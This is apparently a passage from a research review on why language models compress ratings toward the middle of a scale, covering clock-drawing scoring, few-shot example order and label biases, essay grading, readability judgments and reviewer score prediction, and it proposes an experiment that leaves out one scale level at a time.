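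Caution about medical topics does not seem to explain why GPT-5 avoided extreme ratings. It was a possible explanation because models sometimes respond too carefully to harmless medical questions, and a very low score on a dementia test resembles a diagnosis. But removing the medical words did not help. The mean error rose to 0.82, and GPT-5 gave a 5 to only 5 of the 100 drawings at level 5.

This is evidence against the caution hypothesis, but the new prompt changed more than the medical wording. It gave GPT-5 the role of an "image quality assessment expert" instead of a neuropsychology expert, no longer mentioned the NHATS criteria, and stated that the clock should show 11:10. An expert on image quality might mark down a shaky line that a neuropsychologist would ignore. Stating the time could also have made GPT-5 stricter about the position of the hands. Either of these effects could explain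 the missing 5s.

The new prompt also kept the medical name "Clock Drawing Test" for the image, which could still have made a model respond more cautiously. A cleaner experiment would remove only the medical words.

Even the original ratings fit the caution hypothesis poorly. A 0 suggests severe impairment and a 5 suggests none. If GPT-5 had been cautious about giving bad news, it should have avoided 0s much more than 5s, but it underused both.

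### Drawings from Thailand

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test without examples on 386 drawings from a hospital in Bangkok and again found that GPT-5 erred mostly toward the middle of the scale. Three experienced specialists had scored the Thai drawings by majority vote, so the effect is less likely to come from the habits of the NHATS coders.

These drawings are a weaker test of the low end. Raksasat, Teerapittayanon and colleagues, who collected them, gave only 3% of their 3,108 drawings a score of 3 or lower (*Attentive pairwise interaction network for AI-assisted clock drawing test assessment*, 2023). If the 386 drawings had the same mix, about 12 were at levels 0 to 3.

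The specialists' 4s and 5s are uncertain. Raksasat and colleagues write that scorers tend to disagree most about whether a drawing is normal (a 5) or has minor errors (a 4). The specialists also used a different description of the levels, in which a 3 means that the clock shows the wrong time, whereas GPT-5's prompt described a 3 as "mildly distorted". Some of the disagreement between GPT-5 and the specialists may come from these different definitions.

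### Did training on human preferences cause it?

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models learned from people to avoid extreme ratings. Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely. If these people avoid extreme ratings, the model might learn to avoid them too. The clock study does not test this idea.

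It is doubtful that the model learned its rating habits from people's ratings in the way proposed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a guide to the method, explains that developers usually train on rankings of answers instead of ratings. Even when people grade how strongly they prefer one answer, developers often keep only which of the two was better. That step would remove most of any reluctance to use the ends of the scale. People could still teach a model to rate moderately by preferring answers that contain moderate ratings, but that would be a different mechanism.

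People who judge texts don't always avoid the ends of the scale either. In a pilot for *IntelliAsk* (2026), annotators rated research questions from 1 to 5, and more than 85% of their ratings were 1s or 5s. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that identical content in PRISM, a collection of human feedback on models, received ratings across the entire scale.

The most useful evidence would come from comparing base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that have had further training. Sato and colleagues found that ratings clustered near the top of the scale after such training, but that would not explain why GPT-5 gave too few 5s to the best clocks.

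*Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotions, is closer to the question. Versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B from different stages of training rated emotional situations on scales from 1 to 11, for example by how pleasant they were. The final stages, which include training on preferences, concentrated the probability on fewer levels but barely changed the distances between the model's ratings of different emotions. If these stages had taught the model to avoid the ends of the scale, the distances should have shrunk.

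Base models can also have trouble with extreme scores. In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B-Base answer questions and predict the score from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 would give each answer. The model had no preference training, but it still predicted middling scores better than very low or very high ones.

The researchers then trained the model to predict the scores and took two precautions against a bias toward the middle. They penalized large errors disproportionately, because a model can get most of a simple reward by always predicting near the average. They also selected training examples evenly across low, middle and high scores, because most answers score near the middle. After training, the predictions were about equally good across the scale. When the researchers selected examples at random instead, agreement with the judge fell slightly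 on all four sets of questions. These results suggest that a model can become less accurate at the ends of the scale just because extreme scores are rare and hard to predict.

Overconfidence from preference training might even work against inward movement. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models give fairly realistic probabilities on multiple-choice questions, and later training makes these probabilities less accurate. If that training makes the model overconfident, it should be less likely to choose 4 as a safe rating.

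One older result does favour the hypothesis. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023) compared Llama 2 base models with models trained with RLHF, using changes in survey questions that are known to affect people's answers. The RLHF models generally reacted less to these changes. But when the change added or removed a middle option, by switching between an odd and an even number of options, all but one of the RLHF models reacted more than the base models. RLHF may have made the middle option more attractive, but the questions asked for opinions, not ratings of drawings whose correct rating is known.

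One could test the preference-training hypothesis directly by giving the 597 clock drawings to two versions of an open model that can read images, one from before preference training and one from after, with the same 30 examples in the prompt. The examples would help the base model follow the format. If the hypothesis is right, the version with preference training should give fewer 0s and 5s than the base model to the drawings that deserve those scores.

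## Essay grading: varying the number and order of the examples

In the clock test, GPT-5 saw five example drawings for every level, but most prompts contain far fewer examples. A prompt with three examples for a 5-point scale has to leave some levels out, may repeat others, and must put one example last. Studies of essay grading have tested how much these choices matter. These studies took the idea from research on classification, in which a model sorts texts into categories instead of rating them.

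### The most frequent label and the last one

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 tended to repeat the label that occurred most often in its examples (majority-label bias) and the label of the last example (recency bias). In their main test, the model saw four labelled examples and then classified sentences from film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. When one label was more common among the examples, the smallest GPT-3 model in the study strongly favoured it. But the last example could outweigh the majority: when three positive examples were followed by a negative one, the model called nearly 90% of the sentences negative. Reordering four examples could move its accuracy from 54%, near chance, to 93%.

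The same thing happened when there were no fixed labels. GPT-3 completed factual statements, such as where a person was born, after seeing four completed examples. Half of its answers repeated an answer from the examples, although only a quarter should have. It overused the answer from the last example by 16 percentage points and the answer from the first by 8.5.

In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) propose a mechanism for majority-label bias and recency bias. Language models contain attention heads, components that control how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. In two small models, they found 12 heads that mattered most for learning from examples. Disabling these heads cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that the heads compare the new item with each example and pass on the example's label more strongly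 when the two are more similar. A label with three examples then gets three contributions, which would explain majority-label bias. They attribute recency bias to the way the models encode a token's position. Adjusting the heads based on this account reduced majority-label bias by only 22% and recency bias by only 17%, so the account is probably incomplete.

### Correcting the bias with an empty item

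Zhao and colleagues also proposed contextual calibration, the method that Asato and colleagues compared with their random numbers. The model gets the whole prompt, including the examples, with "N/A" in place of the item. With one negative and one positive example in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The correction divides each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty one:

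corrected score(y) = p(y | real item) / p(y | empty item)

Suppose a real sentence gets 0.55 for "positive" and 0.45 for "negative". Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the answer changes to "negative". Because the examples stay in the prompt, the division also corrects for the bias they cause. With four examples, the smallest GPT-3 model's accuracy on the film reviews rose from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest model's accuracy was already high and rose only from 93.6% to 94.3%.

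An empty item may not be neutral, however. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, found that correcting with "N/A" made the model GPT-J lean toward "positive" on sentiment tasks. They replaced "N/A" with words drawn at random from the texts to be classified. This helps when the subject matter itself suggests a label. On a task about hate speech, random English words left GPT-J undecided, but random words from the dataset gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. On three tasks of this kind, GPT-3 with eight examples scored 47.4 out of 100 without correction, 49.8 with contextual calibration and 61.8 with the new method. (The score is macro-F1, which measures accuracy while giving every label equal weight.)

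Another variant handles labels of several tokens, such as "very positive". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long labels are not at a disadvantage, then divide as before. Over eight datasets, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's average macro-F1 from 54.2 to 63.5. But on the only dataset with an ordered scale, film reviews rated from "very negative" to "very positive", it lowered the score from 42.3 to 38.2. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense think the correction was unnecessary there because the examples already covered all five labels.

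A more basic problem with using these methods for grading is that they assume a model should have no preference between the labels when the item is empty. This is reasonable for "positive" and "negative", but an essay that consists of "N/A" or random words deserves the lowest grade. If a model rightly puts most of its probability on "1" for such an essay, the correction will make it give too few 1s to real essays. Asking for a random number, as Asato and colleagues did, avoids this problem because there is no item to grade.

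### 72 essays and 118 prompts

Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, tested whether majority-label and recency bias also affect essay grades. Yoshida selected 72 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Experts had rated 24 of them high, 24 medium and 24 low. The prompts contained a 5-point rubric describing what each score requires and up to three example essays. High examples were scored 4, medium ones 3 and low ones 2.

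Yoshida tested prompts with one, two or three example essays, each rated high, medium or low. These ratings can form 3, 9 or 27 sequences, for a total of 39. Yoshida wrote three prompts for each sequence, using different example essays, and added one prompt without examples, which brought the number of prompts to 118. Three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4, released between June 2023 and January 2024, rated every essay with every prompt, producing 50,976 ratings.

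For the 81 prompts with three examples, Yoshida fitted a regression for each essay and model:

score / 5 = a + b₁H + b₂M + b₃L + c₁H(last) + c₂M(last) + c₃L(last)

H, M and L are the numbers of high, medium and low examples. H(last) is 1 if the last example is high and 0 otherwise, and M(last) and L(last) are defined the same way. Yoshida standardized these predictors, so each coefficient is the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in its predictor. Yoshida then averaged the coefficients over the 72 essays.

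The coefficients are small, but they correspond to larger effects in points. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficient of L(last) is −0.0207. Multiplying by 5 gives −0.10 points per standard deviation. A third of the prompts end with a low example, so the standard deviation of L(last) is 0.47, and ending with a low example changes the score by −0.10 / 0.47, or about −0.22 points, compared with the average ending. Ending with a high example raises the score by 0.16 points. Changing the order of the same examples from low-medium-high to high-medium-low therefore lowers the score by about 0.38 points.

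| Model version | Coefficient, high example last | Coefficient, low example last | Effect of ending with low instead of high |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.0123 | −0.0136 | −0.27 points |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | 0.0136 | −0.0173 | −0.33 points |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | 0.0150 | −0.0207 | −0.38 points |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 0.0020 | −0.0035 | −0.06 points |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | −0.0013 | −0.0010 | 0.00 points |
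| GPT-4, January 2024 | −0.0013 | 0.0011 | +0.03 points |

The last example had a clear effect on GPT-3.5 but little or none on GPT-4. For the two later GPT-4 versions, no coefficient in the table differs significantly from zero.

The number of examples with each score had less effect, and the effect was not always in the expected direction. In the June version of GPT-3.5, more low examples slightly lowered the scores, as majority-label bias predicts. In the January version, more low examples raised the scores. Replacing an early high example with a low one added about 0.06 points. Yoshida counts both results as majority-label bias, but the second looks more like the contrast effect in Parducci's range-frequency theory, where a middling essay gets a better mark when the other essays are weaker. For GPT-4, the numbers of high, medium and low examples had no significant effect on the scores.

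The regression can detect a shift in all scores but is poorly suited to detecting central compression. If medium examples pulled every essay toward a 3, poor essays would gain points and good ones would lose them, and these changes would largely cancel in the average over the 72 essays.

### The best prompt depended on the model version

Yoshida measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa. Ending with a low example instead of a high one raised kappa by about 0.09 for the June version of GPT-3.5 and lowered it by about 0.10 for the November version. Without examples, the June version tended to score too high and the November version too low, so a low example at the end offset the June version's error and added to the November version's. An example can thus improve agreement without making the model better at telling good essays from bad ones.

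The January version of GPT-4 gave scores closest to the experts' when the prompt had no examples. The June version had the highest average agreement and varied least between prompts, although it was the oldest of the three.

These models are now of historical interest, but differences between versions remain a problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, upgrading to a newer version of the same model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, though changes in the hosting platform may have contributed. Examples chosen for one version should therefore be tested again on the next.

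The examples in every one of Yoshida's prompts had only scores of 4, 3 and 2, and the agreement figures cannot show whether the models used levels 1 and 5. Yoshida merged the ratings into three classes before computing kappa, counting 4 and 5 as high and 1 and 2 as low. A model that never gave a 1 or a 5 could therefore get the same kappa as one that gave them often.

In a pilot before the main experiment, GPT-3.5 rated 200 essays with three sets of example scores: 5, 3 and 1; 4.5, 3 and 1.5; and 4, 3 and 2. Yoshida chose the last set because it gave the highest average kappa. Counting the ratings of 1 and 5 under each set would have shown whether more extreme example scores widen the range of ratings.

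### Order effects in newer tests

The last example also seems to have influenced grades in a study of Austrian school-leaving exams, where 1 is the best grade and 5 is a fail. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B grade German essays from 101 exams. In early tests with the grading rubric but no examples, the model gave only grades from 2 to 4. Next, they had it grade several example texts, one at a time, and told it the correct grade after each guess. Its later grades were too harsh when the examples went from best to worst, and too generous when they went from worst to best. Mixed orders, such as 1, 5, 2, 4, 3, did not solve the problem, because the grades for good and bad essays became less accurate.

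The examples got Llama to use the full range of grades. But only 25.7% of its final grades matched the human grader's when the examples were graded 1, 3 and 5, compared with 22.5% with one example for each of the five grades and 20.8% without examples. These differences amount to only a few essays, and one person assigned all the human grades. Another model, Mixtral, gave almost every essay a 3 even though its prompt included the best, the worst and an average text.

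Order still matters when a prompt has many examples that cover every level equally. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, gave ten recent models 25 examples, five for each level from "very negative" to "very positive". Each model rated the same 200 sentences from film reviews four times, with the examples in a different order each time. The rating changed at least once for 10% of sentences with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18% with GPT-5.4 and 33% with Llama 4 Maverick.

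Some of these changes could be chance, since a model may answer differently when it gets the same prompt twice. Chance clearly does not explain the changes in Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings, because repeating a prompt changed none of them, even with random sampling, while reordering the examples changed 18%. These results are evidence that order matters, but they do not show that the ratings moved toward the last example, because the share of changed ratings does not measure direction.

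Whether the examples come before or after the item can matter even more. Moving them from before the sentence to after it lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

### An excess of "yes" examples

Majority-label bias has also appeared in an LLM judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) used Llama-3.1-8B to decide whether answers to questions about videos matched the correct answers. They changed only the judge's four examples. The table shows how many answers the judge accepted out of 200 from each of two datasets.

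| Examples labelled "yes" | NExT-QA (people accepted 56.5%) | MSVD-QA (people accepted 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Three "yes" examples made the judge far too lenient, but three "no" examples did not make it strict. Ahmad and colleagues think the judge already tends to answer "yes", so the "no" examples only offset this tendency. The table gives little support for this explanation, because with balanced examples the judge accepted about as many answers as people did.

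The one-sided pattern was also found with only one set of examples for each imbalance, and the set with three "yes" labels had a different mix of question types. The choice of examples can itself have a large effect. With one example in the prompt, the acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA test set ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws. This variation came partly from the judge and partly from the model that wrote the answers, which saw the same examples. Testing several sets for each ratio would show whether the one-sided pattern is real. Ahmad and colleagues did not test scales with more than two answers.

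### How many examples per level?

Thieffry and Martinc (2026), in *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, had five open models judge how difficult texts were to read, on scales with between 3 and 13 levels. The prompts included zero to three examples of each level. Averaged over models and datasets, the Spearman correlation with the correct levels rose from 0.60 without examples to 0.65 with one per level, and stayed about the same with two or three. The share of exactly correct ratings kept rising as more examples were added.

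The results for Gemma 3 27B, answering without reasoning first, show that examples can help in different ways. Each cell gives the Spearman correlation, then quadratic weighted kappa.

| Examples per level | OneStopEnglish (3 levels) | WeeBit (5 levels) | Newsela (11 levels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 / 0.02 | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.81 / 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.57 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.57 / 0.40 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.79 / 0.59 |
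| 3 | 0.57 / 0.37 | 0.77 / 0.75 | 0.79 / 0.54 |

On Newsela, giving Gemma one example per level barely changed its ranking of the texts, but kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.59. The examples seem to have shown the model where one level ends and the next begins, rather than which texts are harder.

On OneStopEnglish, Gemma probably gave almost every text the same level when the prompt had no examples. Its weighted F1 score, an average of the accuracy at each level, was 0.168. Giving every text the same level would score 0.167 if the three levels were equally common. With one example per level, Gemma's score rose to 0.351, which is too high for a rater that uses only one level.

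The first example raised correlation by an average of 0.016 for models trained to reason before answering, compared with 0.080 for models that answered directly. The gains in kappa differed much less between the two groups, so examples still helped the reasoning models place texts on the scale.

The 0.016 is hard to distinguish from noise. Thieffry and Martinc ran their best reasoning setup twice on the same 567 texts, changing the hardware and the prompt length limit between runs. Its ratings with one example per level changed for 23% of the texts, and the correlation moved by 0.122. In addition, for about a quarter of the Newsela texts, at least one prompt was so long that the text to be rated was cut off. This may be why the average correlation on Newsela fell as the number of examples grew, while on WeeBit, where nothing was cut off, it rose with every added example.

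Examples do not help every model. In *Autorubric* (2026), a test of grading with rubrics, removing the examples lowered the share of ratings within one level of the correct one by 2.5 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano, but raised it by 20.5 for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of these differences may be random variation. The effect of examples also depends on what else the prompt contains. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), a test in a bioinformatics course, models given graded examples but no rubric graded too generously, and providing both worked best.

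Examples can narrow the range of marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models marked 55 scripts, each with five physics essays. Without guidance, the models marked more harshly than the human markers, and their marks varied more. Adding example essays with marks brought the models' average close to the human average, but their marks then varied less than the human marks. With or without the examples, the models' ranking of the scripts barely correlated with the human ranking. The models may simply have stayed close to the marks they had been shown.

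## Predicting reviewers' scores: levels that no example shows

A model that stays close to the scores in its examples may underuse the levels that no example shows. Researchers can test this with online reviews. For each reviewer who has scored at least six films, they can show the model five of the scores, ask it to predict the sixth, and count how often the prediction is below or above all five.

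Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, had eight models predict reviewers' scores for films, recipes and books. Most of the models rarely predicted a score outside the range of the examples in the prompt. A reviewer's past scores are evidence about the next one, so staying within their range is often sensible and doesn't by itself show that the models neglected the other levels.

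### The task

Each prompt described five items, such as the plots of five films, and gave one person's scores for them. It then described a sixth item and asked for the same person's score. The film data contain 702 cases, with scores from 1 to 10, and the recipe and book data contain 1,000 each. The prompt also stated the lowest and highest possible scores, so the model had information about levels that the examples did not show.

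Ryu and Yanaka compared three prompts:

- The scores-only prompt contained just the descriptions and the scores.
- The review prompt added what the person had written about each of the five items.
- The review-writing prompt contained the same reviews, but told the model to write the review it expected from this person before giving the score.

It is hard to predict a person's ratings from a few past ones. In *Do LLMs Understand User Preferences?*, Kang, Ni and colleagues (2023) gave three earlier models up to ten of a person's past ratings. Without extra training, the models did about as well as a rule that always predicts the person's average past rating. On film ratings from 1 to 5, ChatGPT's root mean squared error was 1.01, compared with 1.02 for the rule. On book ratings, the best of the three models had an error of 0.89, compared with 0.85 for the rule.

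### How often the models left the range

Ryu and Yanaka sorted every true score and every prediction into three classes: below the lowest score shown, inside the range, and above the highest score shown. Suppose a person gave five films 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8. Scores from 1 to 5 are then below the range, and 9 and 10 are above it. If the true score is 9 and the model predicts 10, the prediction counts as correct, because both numbers lie above the range. Two measures follow:

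precision = correct predictions outside the range / all predictions outside the range

recall = correct predictions outside the range / all true scores outside the range

True scores often lie outside the range of the example scores. If a person's six scores are all different and a researcher picks the target at random, the target is the highest or lowest score one time in three. Ties make this less common. For the films, 183 of the 702 true scores (26%) were outside the range. The table shows the counts for the scores-only prompt, averaged over six runs for the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

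| | Films (702) | Recipes (1,000) | Books (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True scores outside the range | 183 | 73 | 106 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 | 19 | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 54 | 1 | 14 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34 | 27 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 | 6 | 36 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 23 | fewer than 1 | 6 |
| o3 | 73 | 12 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 7 | 33 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96 | 44 | 119 |

In 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, the model's predictions fell outside the range less often than the true scores did, and in 19 they did so less than half as often. Making so few out-of-range predictions limits recall. Even if all 20 of Gemma 3 27B's out-of-range predictions for films were correct, it would have found only 11% of the 183 out-of-range cases. Ryu and Yanaka report that recall was generally low but precision often reasonable, so the models were somewhat able to identify scores outside the range.

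Many models, but not all, therefore neglected the unshown levels. Claude left the range for books more often than the true scores did, and Llama 3.1 8B came close to the true count for films. Neither predicted well, and how often a model uses unshown levels is a poor guide to how well it predicts. Llama had the lowest rank correlation of the eight models on films, 0.14, and the largest error. Claude had the largest error on books. GPT-4.1 and o3 had the same correlation on films, 0.34, although o3 left the range 73 times and GPT-4.1 only 28 times.

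### What a good forecaster would do

A forecaster who predicts scores outside the range of the examples less often than they occur does not necessarily neglect those scores. Suppose that people who have given 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8 give their next film a 5 or lower with probability 0.15, a 6, 7 or 8 with probability 0.7, and a 9 or 10 with probability 0.15. In 100 such cases, about 30 true scores lie outside the range, but a forecaster who knows nothing else about these people cannot tell which 30. The most likely score and the median are both within the range, so a forecaster who gives the best answer by either standard never predicts a score outside it, even with no reluctance to use other numbers.

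The average of the five scores shown is a forecast of this kind, because it always falls within their range. On all three datasets, it had a lower root mean squared error than all eight models had with the scores-only prompt. On films, its error was 2.24, while the models' errors ranged from 2.30 to 2.72. Squared error favors cautious forecasts, but the average also had a higher rank correlation than every model on recipes and books. On films, four of the models had a higher rank correlation than the average.

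Recipe and book scores bunch at the top of the scale. If a reader has given five books the top score, their range is a single level, and a model can leave it only by predicting a lower score. That means predicting that the reader will like the next book less than all five others. A short description of the book rarely gives a good reason to predict that.

The review prompt shows the same five scores but adds reviews, which helps to distinguish two reasons the models might avoid 9s and 10s: they lack evidence for those scores, or no example has one. If the missing examples were the only reason, adding reviews should make little difference. The table shows the results for films. Each cell gives the number of predictions outside the range, then the Spearman correlation with the true scores.

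| Model | Scores only | With reviews | Writing a review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 164 / 0.14 | 92 / 0.21 | 59 / 0.24 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34 / 0.16 | 60 / 0.24 | 76 / 0.27 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20 / 0.21 | 68 / 0.24 | 51 / 0.25 |
| o3 | 73 / 0.34 | 59 / 0.49 | 45 / 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 / 0.34 | 44 / 0.44 | 27 / 0.39 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 96 / 0.30 | 97 / 0.39 | 98 / 0.42 |

With the reviews in the prompt, Gemma 3 27B predicted scores outside the examples' range more than three times as often. It must have stayed within the range earlier partly because it lacked evidence. The models did use what the reviews said, because the two small models Ryu and Yanaka tested predicted worse when the scores were paired with other people's reviews. But more evidence did not always lead to more predictions outside the range. The reviews improved o3's correlation more than any other model's, and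 o3 left the range less often than before.

Even with reviews, no model came near the 183 true cases. The models may still underuse levels that no example shows, but these data cannot show by how much, because nobody knows how many of the 183 can be predicted from the reviews.

The analysis also leaves out gaps inside the range. Five scores can cover at most half of a 10-level scale. If a person gave 4, 4, 5, 9 and 9, the examples don't show 6, 7 or 8, but the analysis counts a prediction of 7 as inside the range. It therefore wouldn't detect a model that never predicted the levels in such gaps.

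### Writing a review first

With the review prompt, Gemma 3 12B mostly gave films a 6 or a 7. When it had to write the expected review first, its scores spread out and came closer to the true distribution. Ryu and Yanaka suggest that writing the review leads the model to give a more extreme score instead of a neutral one. The correlation rose from 0.24 to 0.27, but the root mean squared error also rose, from 2.38 to 2.47. More extreme scores can increase this error because a wrong guess of 2 or 10 is usually further from the true score than a wrong guess of 6.

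A model can use more levels overall without going beyond the scores shown for a particular person, because it can give the extra 2s and 10s to people whose examples already include such scores. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote a review first, its film scores also spread out, but its predictions outside the range of the person's example scores fell from 92 to 59.

The review-writing prompt did not have this effect on every model. The distribution of o3's film scores hardly changed. On books, GPT-4.1's predictions outside the range fell from 50 to 7 and o3's from 28 to 5. On recipes, both models stayed inside the range in all 1,000 cases, although 73 true scores lay outside it. Perhaps the models imitated the five mostly enthusiastic reviews in the prompt and then gave a score to match. Both models' root mean squared error fell on both datasets, which again suggests that predicting outside the range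 was often a mistake.

### Thinking step by step

Ryu and Yanaka also combined the review-writing prompt with a standard way to make a model reason, which is to start its answer with the words "Let's think step by step". Gemma 3 12B then went back to giving more neutral scores. They tested Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B on three datasets, and the reasoning made the results worse in five of the six combinations of model and dataset.

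Ryu and Yanaka illustrate this with a film that one reviewer gave a 1 out of 10, complaining that it gave Dracula a bad name. Gemma predicted a 7 from the past reviews alone and a 3 after writing a scathing review of its own. When it reasoned first, it listed what the reviewer disliked and liked, and predicted an 8. They think that listing both sides may lead to a "balanced" score, but an 8 is well above the middle of the scale, so the example fits this explanation only loosely.

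Reasoning does not always make ratings worse. Thieffry and Martinc found that models judged the difficulty of texts better when they reasoned before answering. In that task, the text in the prompt contains most of what makes it hard to read, and a model can work through its vocabulary and sentences. But a plot summary and five reviews leave open whether a person will hate a film, and listing points for and against may only restate that uncertainty. Thieffry and Martinc measured accuracy, not how often the models used each level, so their result does not show whether reasoning also pulled those ratings toward the middle.

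### Labels that are missing from the examples

Research on classification gives a reason to expect that models do neglect levels missing from the examples. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones barely lowered performance. The examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs look like and which labels are possible. A model that uses the examples this way would probably not give a score that none of them shows.

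*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested this on three models by leaving out one label. Each prompt contained eight short descriptions of animals, each followed by a label, and then a description of a dog for the model to label. The examples in the balanced version covered dogs, cats, birds and fish, while none in the other version had the label "dog".

| Model | Probability of "dog", balanced | Probability of "dog", label left out | Accuracy, balanced | Accuracy, label left out |
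|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.33 | 0.04 | 78% | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.56 | 0.35 | 78% | 44% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.82 | 0.41 | 92% | 46% |

Without examples, Pythia labelled 80% of the descriptions correctly and Llama 95%. Both models did much worse with examples that omitted the right label than with no examples.

Liu concludes that models treat the labels they have seen as a complete list of answers. That is too strong for these results, because Llama and Qwen still gave the missing label a probability of 35% and 41%. The conclusion fits another of Liu's experiments better, in which the examples had nonsense labels such as "foo" and "vex" and the probability of "dog" stayed below 0.2%.

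The results with animals may not carry over to rating scales. The three models are small base models, and their prompts seem to have contained only examples. A rating prompt normally states the scale, so it allows a 5 even if no example has one. Scores also have an order, which animal labels lack, so a model given examples of a 2 and a 4 can infer where a 3 belongs. GPT-4o inferred the levels in between for words and phrases when its prompt showed only the lowest and highest levels.

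Two other studies suggest that whether a label has one example or none may matter more than the exact mix. In *Beyond Performance*, Reif and Schwartz (2024) gave Llama 2 and Mistral models eight examples for each of 197 tasks with two possible labels. An uneven mix hardly increased the models' bias until one label had a single example or none. This effect is milder than the majority-label effect in the essay and film-review studies, and it suggests that a few examples of a rare level may be enough to limit this bias. However, Reif and Schwartz's conclusion groups one example with none, and the difference between those two cases matters most here.

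*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) looked at prompts with a single example, which show only one label. In one task, models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. With one example, Phi-4 gave the same answer every time. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 gave a mix of answers closer to the true mix with no example than with one example of any label. A single example rating may therefore narrow the range of scale levels a model uses instead of widening it, but no one has shown this for ratings.

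### Removing one level at a time

A direct test would keep the items to be rated the same and change only which level the examples leave out. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and the researcher has two example essays for each level. Five prompts each omit one level, so every prompt contains eight examples. The model rates the same 200 essays with all five prompts, and the researcher counts how often it gives each level. The neglect of level k is then

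neglect(k) = average use of k when another level is missing − use of k when k is missing

For example, a model might give a 5 to 36, 40, 38 and 42 essays when the examples omit levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 respectively, an average of 39. If it gives a 5 to only 21 essays when the examples omit level 5, the neglect is 18 essays, or 9 percentage points. Comparing these prompts with each other, rather than with a full set of ten examples, keeps the number of examples constant. Using token probabilities would make the test more sensitive.

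Essays suit this test better than film scores do. A person's past film scores are a sample of their habits, so a missing 10 is evidence that the person rarely gives one. A researcher chooses example essays to explain a scale, so a missing 5 is not evidence that few other essays deserve one. The model may still treat it as such evidence, so half of the prompts should state that the examples do not reflect how common each level is. If this statement stops the model from neglecting the missing levels, the neglect was a reasonable inference from the examples.

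Comparing different missing levels would also help show how a model uses the examples. If it treats them as a list of permitted answers, it should neglect a missing 3 as much as a missing 5. If it places each essay by comparison with them, it should fill in a missing 3 easily but have more trouble with a missing 5, which has an example on only one side.

Level 3 gives the cleanest result because leaving out the 3s keeps the average of the example ratings at 3. Leaving out the 5s lowers that average to 2.5, which alone could pull all of the model's ratings down.

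Two controls would rule out other explanations:

- The researcher should vary the order of the examples. In one of Liu's experiments, seven examples had the wrong label for the test item and one had the right label. With the right label last, accuracy was 100%, and with the right label first, it was 0%.
- An extra set of prompts should keep the omitted essays but delete their ratings. If the neglect disappears, the model needed to see what such an essay looks like. If it remains, the missing number is responsible.

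Nobody seems to have published this experiment for an ordered rating scale, at least on arXiv. Some studies come close. Kubesch and colleagues compared examples graded 1, 3 and 5 with examples of all five grades, but the number of examples also changed, and they report agreement with the human grader, not how often Llama gave a 2 or a 4. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes showing a judge a good answer with its score, a bad one, or both. This varies which end of the scale the examples cover, but not which single level is missing. When Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues put examples in their prompts, they used the same number from every level. Repeating either study with one level left out at a time would provide the missing experiment.

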